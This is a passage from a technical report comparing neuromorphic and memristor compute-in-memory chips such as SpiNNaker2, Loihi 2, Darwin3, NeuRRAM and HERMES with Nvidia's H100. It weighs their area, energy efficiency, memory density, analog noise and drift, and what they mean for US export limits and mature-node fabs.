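TrueNorth, from 2014, draws by far the least power, less than a tenth of a watt for a chip about half the area of an H100. But its weights have only one bit each, so one of its synaptic operations does much less than an 8-bit multiplication. Published figures for its efficiency also differ about tenfold. Katti and colleagues list 400 billion synaptic operations per joule, or 2.5 picojoules each, while *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 picojoules. The difference probably reflects how busy the chip was, because its fixed power is shared among more operations when many neurons spike. IBM has since retired TrueNorth.

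SpiNNaker2 is easier to compare with ordinary processors. Each of its 152 cores combines a small Arm processor, which can run almost any neuron model in software, with a block of conventional circuits for multiplying matrices. The spiking figure in the table comes from the Arm processors. The 8-bit figure, which makes SpiNNaker2 look competitive, comes from the matrix circuits, the least brain-like part of the chip. If one synaptic event counts as one multiply-accumulate step, the matrix circuits are more than a thousand times as fast as the Arm processors.

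GlobalFoundries makes SpiNNaker2 on its 22FDX process, which puts planar transistors on a thin layer of silicon above an insulator. A voltage applied beneath the insulator adjusts the balance between speed and leakage, which helps the cores run at only 0.5 volts. Ordinary 28-nm processes allow much less of this adjustment, so SpiNNaker2's power figures may be better than a typical mature fab could achieve. Even so, at 0.5 volts the chip draws 235 milliwatts with all its cores asleep, over a quarter of the 825 milliwatts it draws during matrix work.

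### SpiNNaker2's real area

The full SpiNNaker2 chip measures 102 square millimetres, according to Scholze and colleagues. Some surveys, including the one by Katti and colleagues, give its area as 8.76 square millimetres, but a note in Ma and colleagues' comparison shows that this is the size of an eight-core test chip.

The survey therefore divides the full chip's speed by the test chip's area, which gives about 0.5 trillion operations per second per square millimetre instead of the correct 0.045 or so. The H100 reaches about 2.4 without the speedup from skipping zeros, so it is ahead by a factor of about 54 rather than four or five. With SpiNNaker2's theoretical peak of 5.8 trillion operations per second instead of the measured 4.6 trillion, the factor is still more than 40.

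SpiNNaker2's lead over the H100 in energy efficiency also disappears. Katti and colleagues take their figure of 6.4 trillion operations per joule from a 2019 paper, but the chip was still under development in 2020, when *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* reported results from a prototype. Scholze and colleagues measured 2.8 trillion operations per joule on the finished chip at low voltage and 2.1 trillion at full speed. The H100's rated speed and power give about 2.8 trillion.

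Matching an H100 on energy is still a notable result for a 22-nm chip, but it does so only when the data are already in its own memory, and it then runs at half speed. SpiNNaker2's theoretical peak gives it a TPP of about 47 under export rules, or 1% of the 4,800 limit. A planar chip with the same design would need more than 10,000 square millimetres of silicon to reach that limit.

### Where the 22-nm chip wins and loses

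Scholze and colleagues also ran six layers from an image-recognition network and a language model on SpiNNaker2, on Nvidia's A100 (a data-centre processor from 2020) and on the Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small module for robots and other devices. They included the time and energy used to fetch data from external memory. The results depended heavily on the kind of layer.

| Layer | Chip | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
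|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected layer | SpiNNaker2 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| | Jetson | 0.327 | 1.019 |
| | A100 | 0.012 | 1.332 |
| Large matrix multiplication | SpiNNaker2 | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| | Jetson | 0.974 | 8.0 |
| | A100 | 0.034 | 4.2 |

On the small layer, SpiNNaker2 used about a twentieth of the A100's energy and was faster than the Jetson. The A100 drew 107 watts with most of its capacity unused. On the large multiplication, the A100 was about 700 times as fast as SpiNNaker2 and used a quarter of the energy. Data centres try to keep their processors busy with large multiplications, while a sensor or robot often processes one small input at a time.

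On small jobs, a chip's design can matter more than its node. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* compares results for one small fully connected network. The first Loihi, a 14-nm chip, took 3.4 milliseconds and used 372 microjoules per input, while SpiNNaker2 took 1 millisecond and used 7.1 microjoules. The paper attributes Loihi's high energy use mainly to circuits for complex neurons and learning, which the task did not need. The paper has no result for Loihi 2.

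Mature-node spiking chips also exist in some quantity. Sparxity, the Dresden company that sells SpiNNaker2 systems and was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, says it has built 70,000 chips, deployed 12 racks and has 30 customers (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). The chips' total area equals about 100 wafers before defects and edge losses. That is a small order for a commercial fab, so fab capacity is not what limits production. At their measured peak, all 70,000 chips together perform as many 8-bit operations per second as about 160 H100s, whose total area is less than two wafers.

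### Loihi 2 and EUV

Loihi 2 is made with a preproduction version of the Intel 4 process, according to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*. It is also often listed as a 7-nm chip. Both labels refer to the same process, which Intel renamed from 7-nm to Intel 4, as WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* explains.

Intel's brief does not mention lithography, but WikiChip Fuse describes Loihi 2 as the first publicly disclosed Intel chip made with EUV, and AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip* identifies Intel 4 as the company's first EUV process. Loihi 2 therefore depends on ASML's most restricted machines, and its results do not carry over even to FinFET fabs without EUV.

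Intel gives Loihi 2's area as 31 square millimetres. Scholze and colleagues list 60, which is the area of the first Loihi. The throughput of 33.9 trillion operations per second in Katti and colleagues' survey was probably calculated from system-level figures rather than measured on a single chip. It equals the survey's efficiency figure multiplied by its power figure (15 trillion operations per joule × 2.26 watts), and the power figure matches the maximum power per chip of Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips that draws at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel.

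### Why designers moved to finer nodes

Intel used a finer process mainly to fit more memory on each chip. The first Loihi had no external memory, so a larger model always needed more chips. Intel concluded that to be economically viable, the technology had to fit more neurons and synapses on each chip. The weights are stored in SRAM, so its area determines how much of a model fits.

The move from a 14 nm process to the finer Intel 4 roughly halved the area of a Loihi core, from 0.41 square millimetres in the first generation to 0.21 in the second. Memory per core fell slightly, from 208 to 192 kilobytes.

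- Loihi: 208 ÷ 0.41 = about 507 kilobytes per square millimetre
- Loihi 2: 192 ÷ 0.21 = about 914 kilobytes per square millimetre

If every byte of memory held a weight, a billion 8-bit weights would take up about 1,970 square millimetres of Loihi cores or 1,090 of Loihi 2 cores. These areas include each core's logic, which changed between the two chips, so the 1.8-fold reduction only roughly indicates the effect of the newer manufacturing process. Still, it is well below the factor of four that two generations of shrinking would once have brought.

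Moving from very old to mature processes increased memory density much more. The original SpiNNaker chip, made at 130 nm, has 1.8 megabytes of SRAM in 102 square millimetres. SpiNNaker2, made at 22 nm, has 19.8 megabytes in the same area, eleven times as much. A 22-nm fab therefore already provides most of the improvement in memory density since 130 nm. Loihi 2, made on a newer process, still has about four times as much memory per square millimetre as SpiNNaker2, measured over the whole chip. Part of that difference comes from SpiNNaker2's Arm processors and its interfaces to external memory.

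External memory can make up for the shortage of SRAM, but it is slow. SpiNNaker2 has two interfaces that each transfer up to 25.6 gigabits per second, or 6.4 gigabytes per second together. A chip running a language model normally has to read all the model's weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. With a billion 8-bit weights in external memory, SpiNNaker2 could generate at most about six tokens per second. That might be enough for one person using a small device, but not for a data centre.

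Better compression can also make up for larger memory cells. A convolution applies the same small filter across an entire image, so Loihi 2 stores the filter's weights only once. Intel reports that this lets the chip hold 17 times as many synapses for some convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues report that Darwin3, a 22-nm chip, reduces the memory such networks need by a factor of between 6.8 and 200. Chips from a mature fab can use this compression as easily as chips from an advanced one. But it depends on weights that repeat, and most of the weights in a large language model are different numbers.

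### Darwin3 and the Darwin Monkey machine

Darwin3 comes from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. The 358.5-square-millimetre chip has 575 neuron cores with up to 4,096 neurons each, or 2.35 million in total. The team first tested it in December 2022. It recognised hand gestures with 89.6% accuracy in about 6 milliseconds, and reached 96% on handwritten digits after learning on the chip itself.

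The design shows that a Chinese team can build a large spiking chip at a mature node, but it provides little evidence about China's own fabs. Ma and colleagues used a 22-nm process from GlobalFoundries, an American company, with the same type of transistor as SpiNNaker2. To make the chip in China, the team would have to adapt the design to a Chinese process and would probably lose some of the power savings.

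Darwin Monkey is a rack-scale Chinese machine with 960 chips, more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The survey does not name the chip's process or foundry. The neuron count is consistent with Darwin3, since 960 chips with 2.35 million neurons each would have about 2.26 billion. If the machine uses Darwin3, it contains about 344,000 square millimetres of silicon, or nearly five wafers.

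Hala Point has half as many neurons as Darwin Monkey and slightly more synapses, in about 36,000 square millimetres of silicon, or half a wafer. Yet the machines draw similar power, about 2,000 watts for Darwin Monkey and up to 2,600 for Hala Point. The comparison is loose because neurons on different chips do different amounts of work, but it fits the other evidence that an older node increases a spiking chip's silicon area much more than its energy use.

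### Language models on spiking hardware

SpiNNaker2 has the clearest measured result. Scholze and colleagues report that a small language model used 65 millijoules per inference on the chip, about one-eighteenth of the 1.19 joules it used on an A100, but ran eight times slower on SpiNNaker2. The model was a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one word to the next, and its units sent messages only when their values crossed a threshold.

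According to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), the original paper on this model, one quarter of each core's SRAM usually holds the program, and the rest holds weights and intermediate values. That leaves less than 15 megabytes across the chip, so fewer than 15 million 8-bit weights fit on it. The A100 was also handling one input at a time. In a data centre it would process many together and spread the energy for reading each weight across all of them, which would shrink SpiNNaker2's energy advantage.

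Loihi 2 has also run language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes how the chip's cores can skip zeros scattered irregularly among the weights and send each other only non-zero messages. Xu and colleagues cite a model that ran on several Loihi 2 chips with up to ten times less energy and four times the throughput of edge GPUs, the small graphics processors in robots and similar devices. Each of the model's weights could take only three values. At two bits per weight, a billion such weights would fill the synaptic memory of about 15 Loihi 2 chips.

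IBM's NorthPole has run a larger model. NorthPole keeps its memory beside its computing circuits, as TrueNorth did, but it does not use spikes. IBM made it at 12 nm, a FinFET process, so it is not a mature-node chip. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* describes a test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights, with higher energy efficiency and lower latency than Nvidia's L4, L40S, A100 and H100. The weights took 4 bits each, or 1.5 gigabytes in total, about half of the cards' combined SRAM. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for the values passing through the model, while the Nvidia chips used 16-bit ones, so part of the advantage came from lower precision.

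NorthPole is the only chip here that comes near the US export limits on chip performance. Scholze and colleagues list it at 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,600. That is the lowest score at which entry 3A090 can apply, and at that score it can apply only if the chip has no more than 500 square millimetres of logic.

Larger spiking models exist as software. Xu and colleagues converted four open language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. Their method rounds each value in the model to a small whole number and represents it as a short series of spikes, so that additions replace the large matrix multiplications. They report that this uses up to 13 times less energy than an ordinary 4-bit version, and offer the method as inspiration for future chips. A chip would still have to store the weights, and at 4 bits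 each, 14 billion weights take up 7 gigabytes, more than the combined SRAM of 280 Loihi 2 chips or 350 SpiNNaker2 chips.

Patel and Singh concluded in August 2026 that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model. They estimate that the largest spiking language models demonstrated so far are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in everyday use. BrainChip, which sells a 28-nm spiking processor called Akida, is aiming for about 1.2 billion weights on a single device. Like Katti and colleagues, Patel and Singh expect neuromorphic chips to be used mainly in small devices in the near term. They say anything larger depends on better software and better ways of training spiking models.

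Their verdict is about single chips, but a very large machine could in principle hold a frontier-scale model. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill the SRAM of about 50,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, more than two-thirds of the total that Sparxity reports having built. The largest installation that Scholze and colleagues describe, at the Technical University of Dresden, has 35,000 chips in eight racks. The software to run large workloads across it is still under development.

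## NeuRRAM and HERMES, chips that compute in memristors

SRAM area limits the size of the models that digital spiking chips can run. Memristors could get around that limit if they fit enough weights on a chip made in a mature-node fab. The fullest measurements of this approach come from two research chips. NeuRRAM, from 2022, combines resistive memory (RRAM) with 130-nm circuits. IBM's HERMES, described in a journal in 2023, combines phase-change memory (PCM) with 14-nm circuits.

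In RRAM, a voltage pulse forms or breaks a thin conducting path through an oxide. In PCM, a heating pulse switches a small region between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts poorly. Both kinds of memristor can also be set to conductance levels between these extremes.

### How an array multiplies

A memristor array is a grid of wires with a memory cell wherever a row crosses a column. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows. The chip applies an input to a row as a voltage, V, and by Ohm's law each cell on the row passes a current of

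I = G × V

The cells in a column share an output wire, where their currents add up. The total is a dot product, the sum of all the inputs multiplied by their weights:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two outputs. The first output has weights 1 and 3, so it should be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The second has weights 2 and −2, so it should be 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 2. If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1 and 10 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, then a current of 1 microampere (µA) represents a result of 1.

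Conductance can't be negative, so the chip stores each signed weight in a pair of cells on neighbouring rows and drives the two rows with opposite voltages. One cell holds the weight if it is positive, and the other holds it if it is negative. The table leaves out the first input's negative row because both of that input's weights are positive.

| Row | Voltage | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
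| First input | 0.2 V | 10 µS, 2 µA | 20 µS, 4 µA |
| Second input, positive cells | 0.1 V | 30 µS, 3 µA | 0 µS, 0 µA |
| Second input, negative cells | −0.1 V | 0 µS, 0 µA | 20 µS, −2 µA |
| Total | | 5 µA | 2 µA |

Real cells always conduct a little. NeuRRAM's lowest setting is 1 µS, so its pair for the weight of −2 would contribute −1.9 µA instead of −2 µA.

All the multiplications happen at once. An array of 256 by 256 weights performs 65,536 of them in one step, without moving any weight.

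NeuRRAM and HERMES each vary this scheme. HERMES represents a larger input with a longer pulse instead of a higher voltage. NeuRRAM leaves the output wire unconnected and measures the voltage at which it settles, which is the average of the input voltages weighted by the conductances. Measuring voltage instead of current avoids the bulky circuits that a chip needs to absorb large currents. In the example, column 2 would settle at 2 µA ÷ 40 µS = 0.05 volts, and multiplying this by the column's known total conductance of 40 µS gives the answer, 2 µA.

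### What surrounds the array

An array only multiplies and adds. Input drivers turn digital numbers into voltages or pulses, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn each column's output back into a number. When a layer is too big for one array, the chip splits it across several, converts each partial result and adds them digitally. Digital circuits also apply the simple non-linear functions between layers and carry data from array to array.

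Precise converters take so much area and energy that designers tend to use coarse ones, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) explain in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. A 6-bit converter can distinguish only 64 levels. If its range covers the largest outputs, different small outputs can get the same level, but a narrower range cuts off the largest outputs.

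These supporting circuits take up most of the area on some of the chips. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *3D-NAND-CIM* that memory fills only about 1.1 of the 16.5 square millimetres in a 65-nm RRAM design from 2025. They put the memory arrays of HERMES at about 34 square millimetres, less than a quarter of the chip.

### NeuRRAM

*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, a chip from four American universities and Tsinghua University in Beijing. A foundry made the transistors and the first four metal layers on a standard 130-nm process, and the team then added the memristors and the remaining wiring in a laboratory. The chip measures 159 square millimetres and has 48 cores, each with an array of 256 by 256 cells. Each weight takes two cells, so the chip can hold about 1.6 million weights.

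The team ran four small networks and measured the results on the chip itself, whereas many earlier projects had simulated part of the work:

- NeuRRAM recognised handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy.
- It sorted small colour images into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 test) with 85.7% accuracy.
- It recognised spoken commands with 84.7% accuracy.
- It repaired damaged images of digits, reducing the error by 70%.

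Wan and colleagues consider this comparable to software with 4-bit weights, which scored 87.0% on CIFAR-10. The largest of the four networks had only about 281,000 weights. A separate programmable chip on the same board stored intermediate data and added up partial results. Wan and colleagues say a finished product would need to perform these functions on the memristor chip itself.

### HERMES

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes HERMES, a more complete design. The chip measures 144 square millimetres and has 64 cores, which hold 4.2 million weights in total. Each weight uses four phase-change memory devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Each core has 256 converters, one for every output, so it can read its whole array at once. The chip also has digital circuits for the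 functions between layers.

HERMES has two ways of reading its arrays. In the fast mode, it handles positive and negative inputs and weights together, which takes 133 nanoseconds. In the precise mode, it handles the four combinations of signs one after another, because PCM conducts slightly differently in the two directions. This takes 520 nanoseconds. Each weight accounts for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the peak speeds are:

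- Fast mode: 4.19 million × 2 ÷ 133 ns = 63.1 trillion operations per second (TOPS)
- Precise mode: 4.19 million × 2 ÷ 520 ns = 16.1 TOPS

IBM measured all its accuracy results in the precise mode. HERMES scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10, against 93.7% for the same network in software. It predicted the next character of a text almost as well as software, and its photo captions scored about the same as software's. The captioning network's 4.1 million weights filled all 64 cores, though software had already extracted the features of each image. Data also left the chip between layers, because the links between cores couldn't carry them.

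One layer of the image network took 1.52 microseconds in the precise mode and 1.13 in the fast mode. The multiplication took 0.52 and 0.13 microseconds of that, and the digital circuits took the remaining microsecond in both modes. Faster memristors would therefore barely speed up the layer in the fast mode.

IBM made HERMES by taking 14-nm wafers from a foundry and adding phase-change memory at its Albany research site. The chip's transistors are FinFETs, so HERMES, the best-documented fast memristor chip, falls within the 16/14-nm threshold in US export rules, and a mature-node fab cannot make it.

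PCM itself doesn't require FinFETs. *From device non-idealities to computation accuracy*, by Ding, Di and colleagues, cites a 2025 PCM core with eight arrays of 512 by 512 weights, built on a planar 28-nm process. The core's transistors sit on an insulating layer, like SpiNNaker2's.

### Speed and energy against an H100

Le Gallo and colleagues compare HERMES with several other chips that compute in memory. In the table, speed per unit area is peak speed divided by the area of the whole chip. The H100's figures leave out the speedup from skipping zeros. NOR flash is an older type of memory that stores electric charge, so it isn't a memristor, but it can multiply in the same way.

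| Chip | Process | Weights on chip | TOPS | TOPS per mm² | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM | 130 nm | 1.6 million | 0.75 | 0.005 | 16 |
| PCM chip, 2022 | 40 nm | 0.4 million | 0.48 | 0.026 | 20.5 |
| RRAM chip, 2021 | 22 nm | 0.5 million | 0.03 | 0.006 | 15.6 |
| NOR flash chip, 2022 | 40 nm | 80 million | 16.6 | 0.087 | 5.2 |
| HERMES, precise mode | 14 nm | 4.2 million | 16.1 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
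| HERMES, fast mode | 14 nm | 4.2 million | 63.1 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5-nm class | kept in external memory | 1,979 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Per square millimetre, the H100 is about 5.5 times as fast as HERMES in its fast mode and 22 times as fast as HERMES in its precise mode. By the same measure, it is about 28 times as fast as the 40-nm flash chip and more than 500 times as fast as NeuRRAM, even though NeuRRAM's figure is for easier 4-bit inputs. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about 2,600 NeuRRAM chips, or six whole wafers if no chips were defective. It would take about a third of a wafer of flash chips.

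Published figures for HERMES look better because they leave out part of the chip's area. Le Gallo and colleagues report 1.55 and 0.40 TOPS per square millimetre, counting only the 41 square millimetres that do the multiplying. They also report that HERMES is more than 15 times as fast per unit area as earlier multi-core memristor chips, but they use the full area of those chips. With the full area of HERMES as well, its lead over the 40-nm PCM chip in the precise mode shrinks to a factor of about four.

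The energy column is the best evidence for older processes. Every mature-node chip in the table performs about two to seven times as many operations per joule as the H100. A power-limited device could benefit from that efficiency even if the chip were slow.

However, these peak figures cover only the multiplication. The HERMES image layer has 2,016 × 224 weights, which require about 903,000 operations. With the digital work included, it used 1.51 microjoules in the precise mode, or about 0.6 trillion operations per joule. The captioning network's main layer reached about 0.8 trillion. Most of the memristor chips' apparent advantage can therefore disappear when the energy used outside the array is counted. These figures don't prove that the H100 is more efficient, because it also falls short of its rating in practice, especially on small jobs.

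### Why the weights take so much room

HERMES holds fewer weights than SRAM could in the same area, although memristors were expected to hold more. It stores about 29,000 weights per square millimetre, measured over the whole chip. SpiNNaker2, on an older 22-nm process, has room for about 194,000 8-bit weights per square millimetre. The first Loihi is a closer comparison because, like HERMES, it is a 14-nm chip. Per square millimetre of core, its SRAM could hold about eleven times as many 8-bit weights as HERMES stores in PCM. Storing a billion weights would take nearly half a wafer of HERMES chips.

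The circuits that write the memristors are larger than the tiny memristors they serve. Each weight in HERMES needs eight transistors as well as four PCM devices, and takes up about 8 square micrometres. Resetting a device takes a current of 700 microamperes. Katti and colleagues list limited weight density and variation between PCM devices among the main problems of this type of chip.

Wan and colleagues explain that the density of NeuRRAM's cells likewise depends on write voltage and current rather than on the fabrication process. Preparing an RRAM cell for first use takes more than 4 volts, so each cell has a thick, high-voltage transistor about 1 micrometre wide. A finer node wouldn't shrink that transistor much unless the memristor could also work at a lower voltage and current.

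Other parts benefit more from a finer node. Digital logic shrinks most easily. Closer wiring has less capacitance, so switching it takes less energy. Converters shrink only partly, because many contain capacitors that must match, and small capacitors vary more. NeuRRAM's designers chose a large capacitor, which slows the chip.

Wan and colleagues projected that moving NeuRRAM from 130 nm to 7 nm, and improving the memristors to match, would cut energy use by a factor of 34 and make each step run almost 16 times as fast. More closely spaced wires account for a factor of 8.5 in the energy saving, and lower voltages for most of the rest. This projection weakens the argument for a gap, since the designers of a mature-node memristor chip expect large gains from an advanced node.

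### Noise, drift and slow writing

A digital memory cell only has to store a recognizable 1 or 0. An analog cell stores a weight as its conductance, which several things can change, and any change alters the weight.

Programming a cell leaves an initial error in its conductance. NeuRRAM applies a small pulse, reads the result and repeats until the conductance is within 1 µS of the target, which takes 8.5 pulses on average. The conductance then relaxes, losing much of that precision within a second. The typical spread is 2.8 µS on a scale that runs to 40 µS, and repeating the procedure three times reduces it to about 2 µS. With its remaining errors, HERMES multiplies about as precisely as a digital chip with 3- or 4-bit weights.

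Reading adds further errors. The current fluctuates slightly from one reading to the next, and the voltage drops along the wires, with larger drops when many cells conduct at once. Running several of NeuRRAM's cores together therefore made the results less accurate.

PCM also drifts for as long as it holds a weight. Le Gallo and colleagues give the usual formula:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν sets the rate of drift. If ν is 0.05 for one device, its conductance falls to 59% of the first reading between one minute and 30 days after programming. A chip can correct most of this drift by multiplying all its outputs by the same factor. But a neighbouring device with a ν of 0.06 falls to 53%, so its weight is still 10% too low after the correction, and this error keeps growing.

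Writing to the cells is also slow. Wan and colleagues estimate that a fully integrated version of NeuRRAM would need 56 microseconds per cell. Writing all 3.1 million cells one at a time would take about three minutes. Writing a billion weights, each stored in two cells, would take 31 hours. Chips can write many cells in parallel, as HERMES does with 32 per core, but this requires more writing circuits.

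Each write also wears the material, and after enough writes a device stops switching reliably. This hardly matters for a chip that stores one finished model and only reads it. Training is much harder because it adjusts the weights repeatedly. A million training steps at NeuRRAM's 8.5 pulses per write would put 8.5 million pulses through each cell. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, avoid some of these writes in simulations with language models of 1 and 8 billion weights. They leave the original weights fixed, train a small set of added ones, and save up small changes before writing them.

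### Training a network to tolerate noise

The main remedy for these errors is noise-aware training. Engineers train the network on a conventional computer and add random errors to its weights during training, so that it learns to give the right answer despite them. This makes the network spread its reliance over more weights. Otherwise it may rely heavily on a few large ones, and an error in one of those does great damage.

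For NeuRRAM, training with noise raised simulated accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25% to 86%. The physical chip reached only 83.7%, because the simulation left out effects such as voltage drops. The team then wrote the network to the chip one layer at a time. After each layer, it measured the chip's outputs and retrained the remaining layers to compensate, which raised accuracy to 85.7%.

HERMES didn't need such tuning for each chip, but IBM still trained its networks with simulated noise, so both projects depended on conventional processors to prepare their models. This preparation takes little computation for a small network. But a buyer cut off from advanced chips can't use memristor hardware for a large language model without either some of those chips or a finished model that tolerates noise.

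### Language models on chips and in simulation

IBM has run two larger networks on 14-nm PCM hardware. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a speech model whose 45 million weights took more than 140 million PCM devices across five chips. The chips lacked the digital processors and SRAM that a marketable product would need for the supporting work.

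In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin, Rasch and colleagues ran a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its 12 layers share one set of 7.1 million weights, so the model fitted on a single chip. Its average accuracy on seven language tests was 1.8% below the software version's. Noise-aware training had improved the average by 4.4%. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut this loss to less than 1%.

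Simulations use far larger models. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues retrained two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the 1-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to tolerate analog noise. The retrained models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. According to Karfakis and Gupta, the retraining used billions of tokens.

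Karfakis and Gupta aim to avoid that expense. Their method rewrites each layer so that it computes the same function but suffers less from analog errors:

1. They subtract each input's long-run average, whose effect on the output is constant, and add that effect back digitally.
2. They mix the weights with a rotation, a reversible operation that spreads large values over many cells.
3. After the array has done its work, digital circuits reverse the rotation of the outputs.

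The rotation helps because it can shrink the largest weight in a row. For example, a suitable rotation turns weights of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four weights of size 4. The largest weight determines how many units of weight each microsiemens represents, so halving it also halves the weight error caused by a given error in conductance.

The method was tested on models with up to 14 billion weights. In ordinary software, Phi-4, a Microsoft language model of that size, averages 74.4% on a set of benchmarks. On simulated RRAM with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, it scored 27.0%. The rewritten version scored 72.2% without any retraining. The method would remove much of the need for advanced processors to adapt an existing model, but not to train one.

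Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, is about 2,000 times the size of the transformer that Mackin and colleagues ran on a chip. Simulation overestimated NeuRRAM's accuracy by more than two percentage points on a network with fewer than 300,000 weights, so a simulation of Phi-4 is only a rough guide to how it would perform on real hardware.

Language models also need a kind of memory that memristors handle poorly. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache and reads them to produce the next token. The cache changes with every token, but memristors are slow to write and wear out, so Karfakis and Gupta leave this part of the computation to digital circuits. Patel and Singh calculate that an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, stored at 16 bits, has 16 gigabytes of weights and needs 17.2 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. A memristor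 chip that held all of a model's weights might therefore still need a lot of fast conventional memory, which is itself a chokepoint.

Other researchers want to do this part in analog circuits too, using cells that store charge and tolerate frequent rewriting. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns that the number of intermediate results grows with the length of the text, and that converting them all to digital form can cancel the savings in area and energy. Noise is another obstacle. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, find that the layers that prepare data for this step are the most sensitive to it.

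### Stacked arrays

Designers can also fit in more weights by stacking memory cells vertically, and some ways of doing so need little fine lithography. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* describes vertical RRAM, in which a fab deposits a stack of metal layers, etches holes through all of them at once and coats the holes with the memristor material. A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a layer. Only one printing step has to be very precise, however many layers the stack has. Researchers have demonstrated this with small test devices.

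The most advanced stacked chip that computes in memory uses flash. Narayanan and colleagues, from IBM and the American memory maker Micron, bonded a 14-nm logic chip to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. They stored an 11-million-weight image network in the flash and ran it there, using software for the steps between layers. The network scored 96.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.4% in software. On a harder test with 100 classes, it scored 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software.

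The design holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. Narayanan and colleagues compare this with 28,000 for HERMES, but their own figure counts only the circuits needed for the computation, while the HERMES figure covers the whole chip. Measured the same way, the improvement is about 50-fold rather than more than 170-fold. At 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, a billion weights would take about 200 square millimetres, compared with 1,090 for the cores of Loihi 2, although the flash weights are only about as precise as 3-bit numbers.

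Stacking increases storage but not speed. The chip reads one of its 48 tested layers at a time, and its peak of 0.58 TOPS per square millimetre is below the 1.55 that HERMES reaches on a similar measure. This tradeoff may suit mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token but must keep all of them in memory. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) cites 2025 work by Büchel's group that found these models scale better on stacked analog arrays than ordinary models do.

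For a mature-node fab, the split of the area matters most. The flash takes up only about 0.25 of the 5 square millimetres, and converters, drivers and control circuits fill the rest. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink these circuits by removing features that only a test chip needs. On an older process, the circuits would probably grow and make the whole design larger. The 16/14-nm limit in the US rules also covers the FinFET logic chip, although flash with only the 48 layers tested would stay below the rules' 128-layer limit.

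## The Peking University matrix solver and China's research on alternative chips

NeuRRAM and HERMES use memristors to multiply. In October 2025, a team led by Sun Zhong at Peking University described a memristor chip that does the reverse, solving matrix equations. Press reports soon made it the best-known candidate for AI hardware that needs no advanced fab. The paper, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Electronics*. Entechonline's *Revolutionizing Matrix Solving* reports that a foundry made the chips on a 40-nm process, a mature node. Each cell has one transistor and one RRAM device, which can be set to any of eight conductance levels.

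### Solving instead of multiplying

A multiplying array takes a stored matrix A and an input x and produces b = Ax. Sun's chip takes A and b and solves for x. On a digital processor, solving is much more work than multiplying A by one input, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's width instead of the square.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, which Sun co-wrote, describes how the circuit solves Ax = b. The array stores A as conductances, and each row also receives a current that represents −b. An amplifier on each row feeds its output voltage back into the columns. If the currents on a row don't cancel, its amplifier changes its output, which also changes the currents on the other rows. The voltages change continuously, rather than in a long series of steps, until the currents cancel on every row. At that point Ax − b = 0, and the amplifiers'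 voltages are the solution x.

The answer can only be as precise as the stored conductances, and eight levels amount to 3 bits. For multiplication, engineers can get more precision from such cells by bit slicing. They split each number into pieces of a few bits, store the pieces in separate arrays, and add up the results with the right scaling. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that this is difficult in a solving circuit because the feedback runs through the whole array, so the pieces can't work separately. According to the roadmap, precise solving might eventually need a hybrid of analog and digital circuits.

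### Repeated correction

Sun's team left the solving circuit rough and put the precision into a second circuit that multiplies. The procedure is an old one from numerical mathematics:

1. The rough circuit finds an approximate solution.
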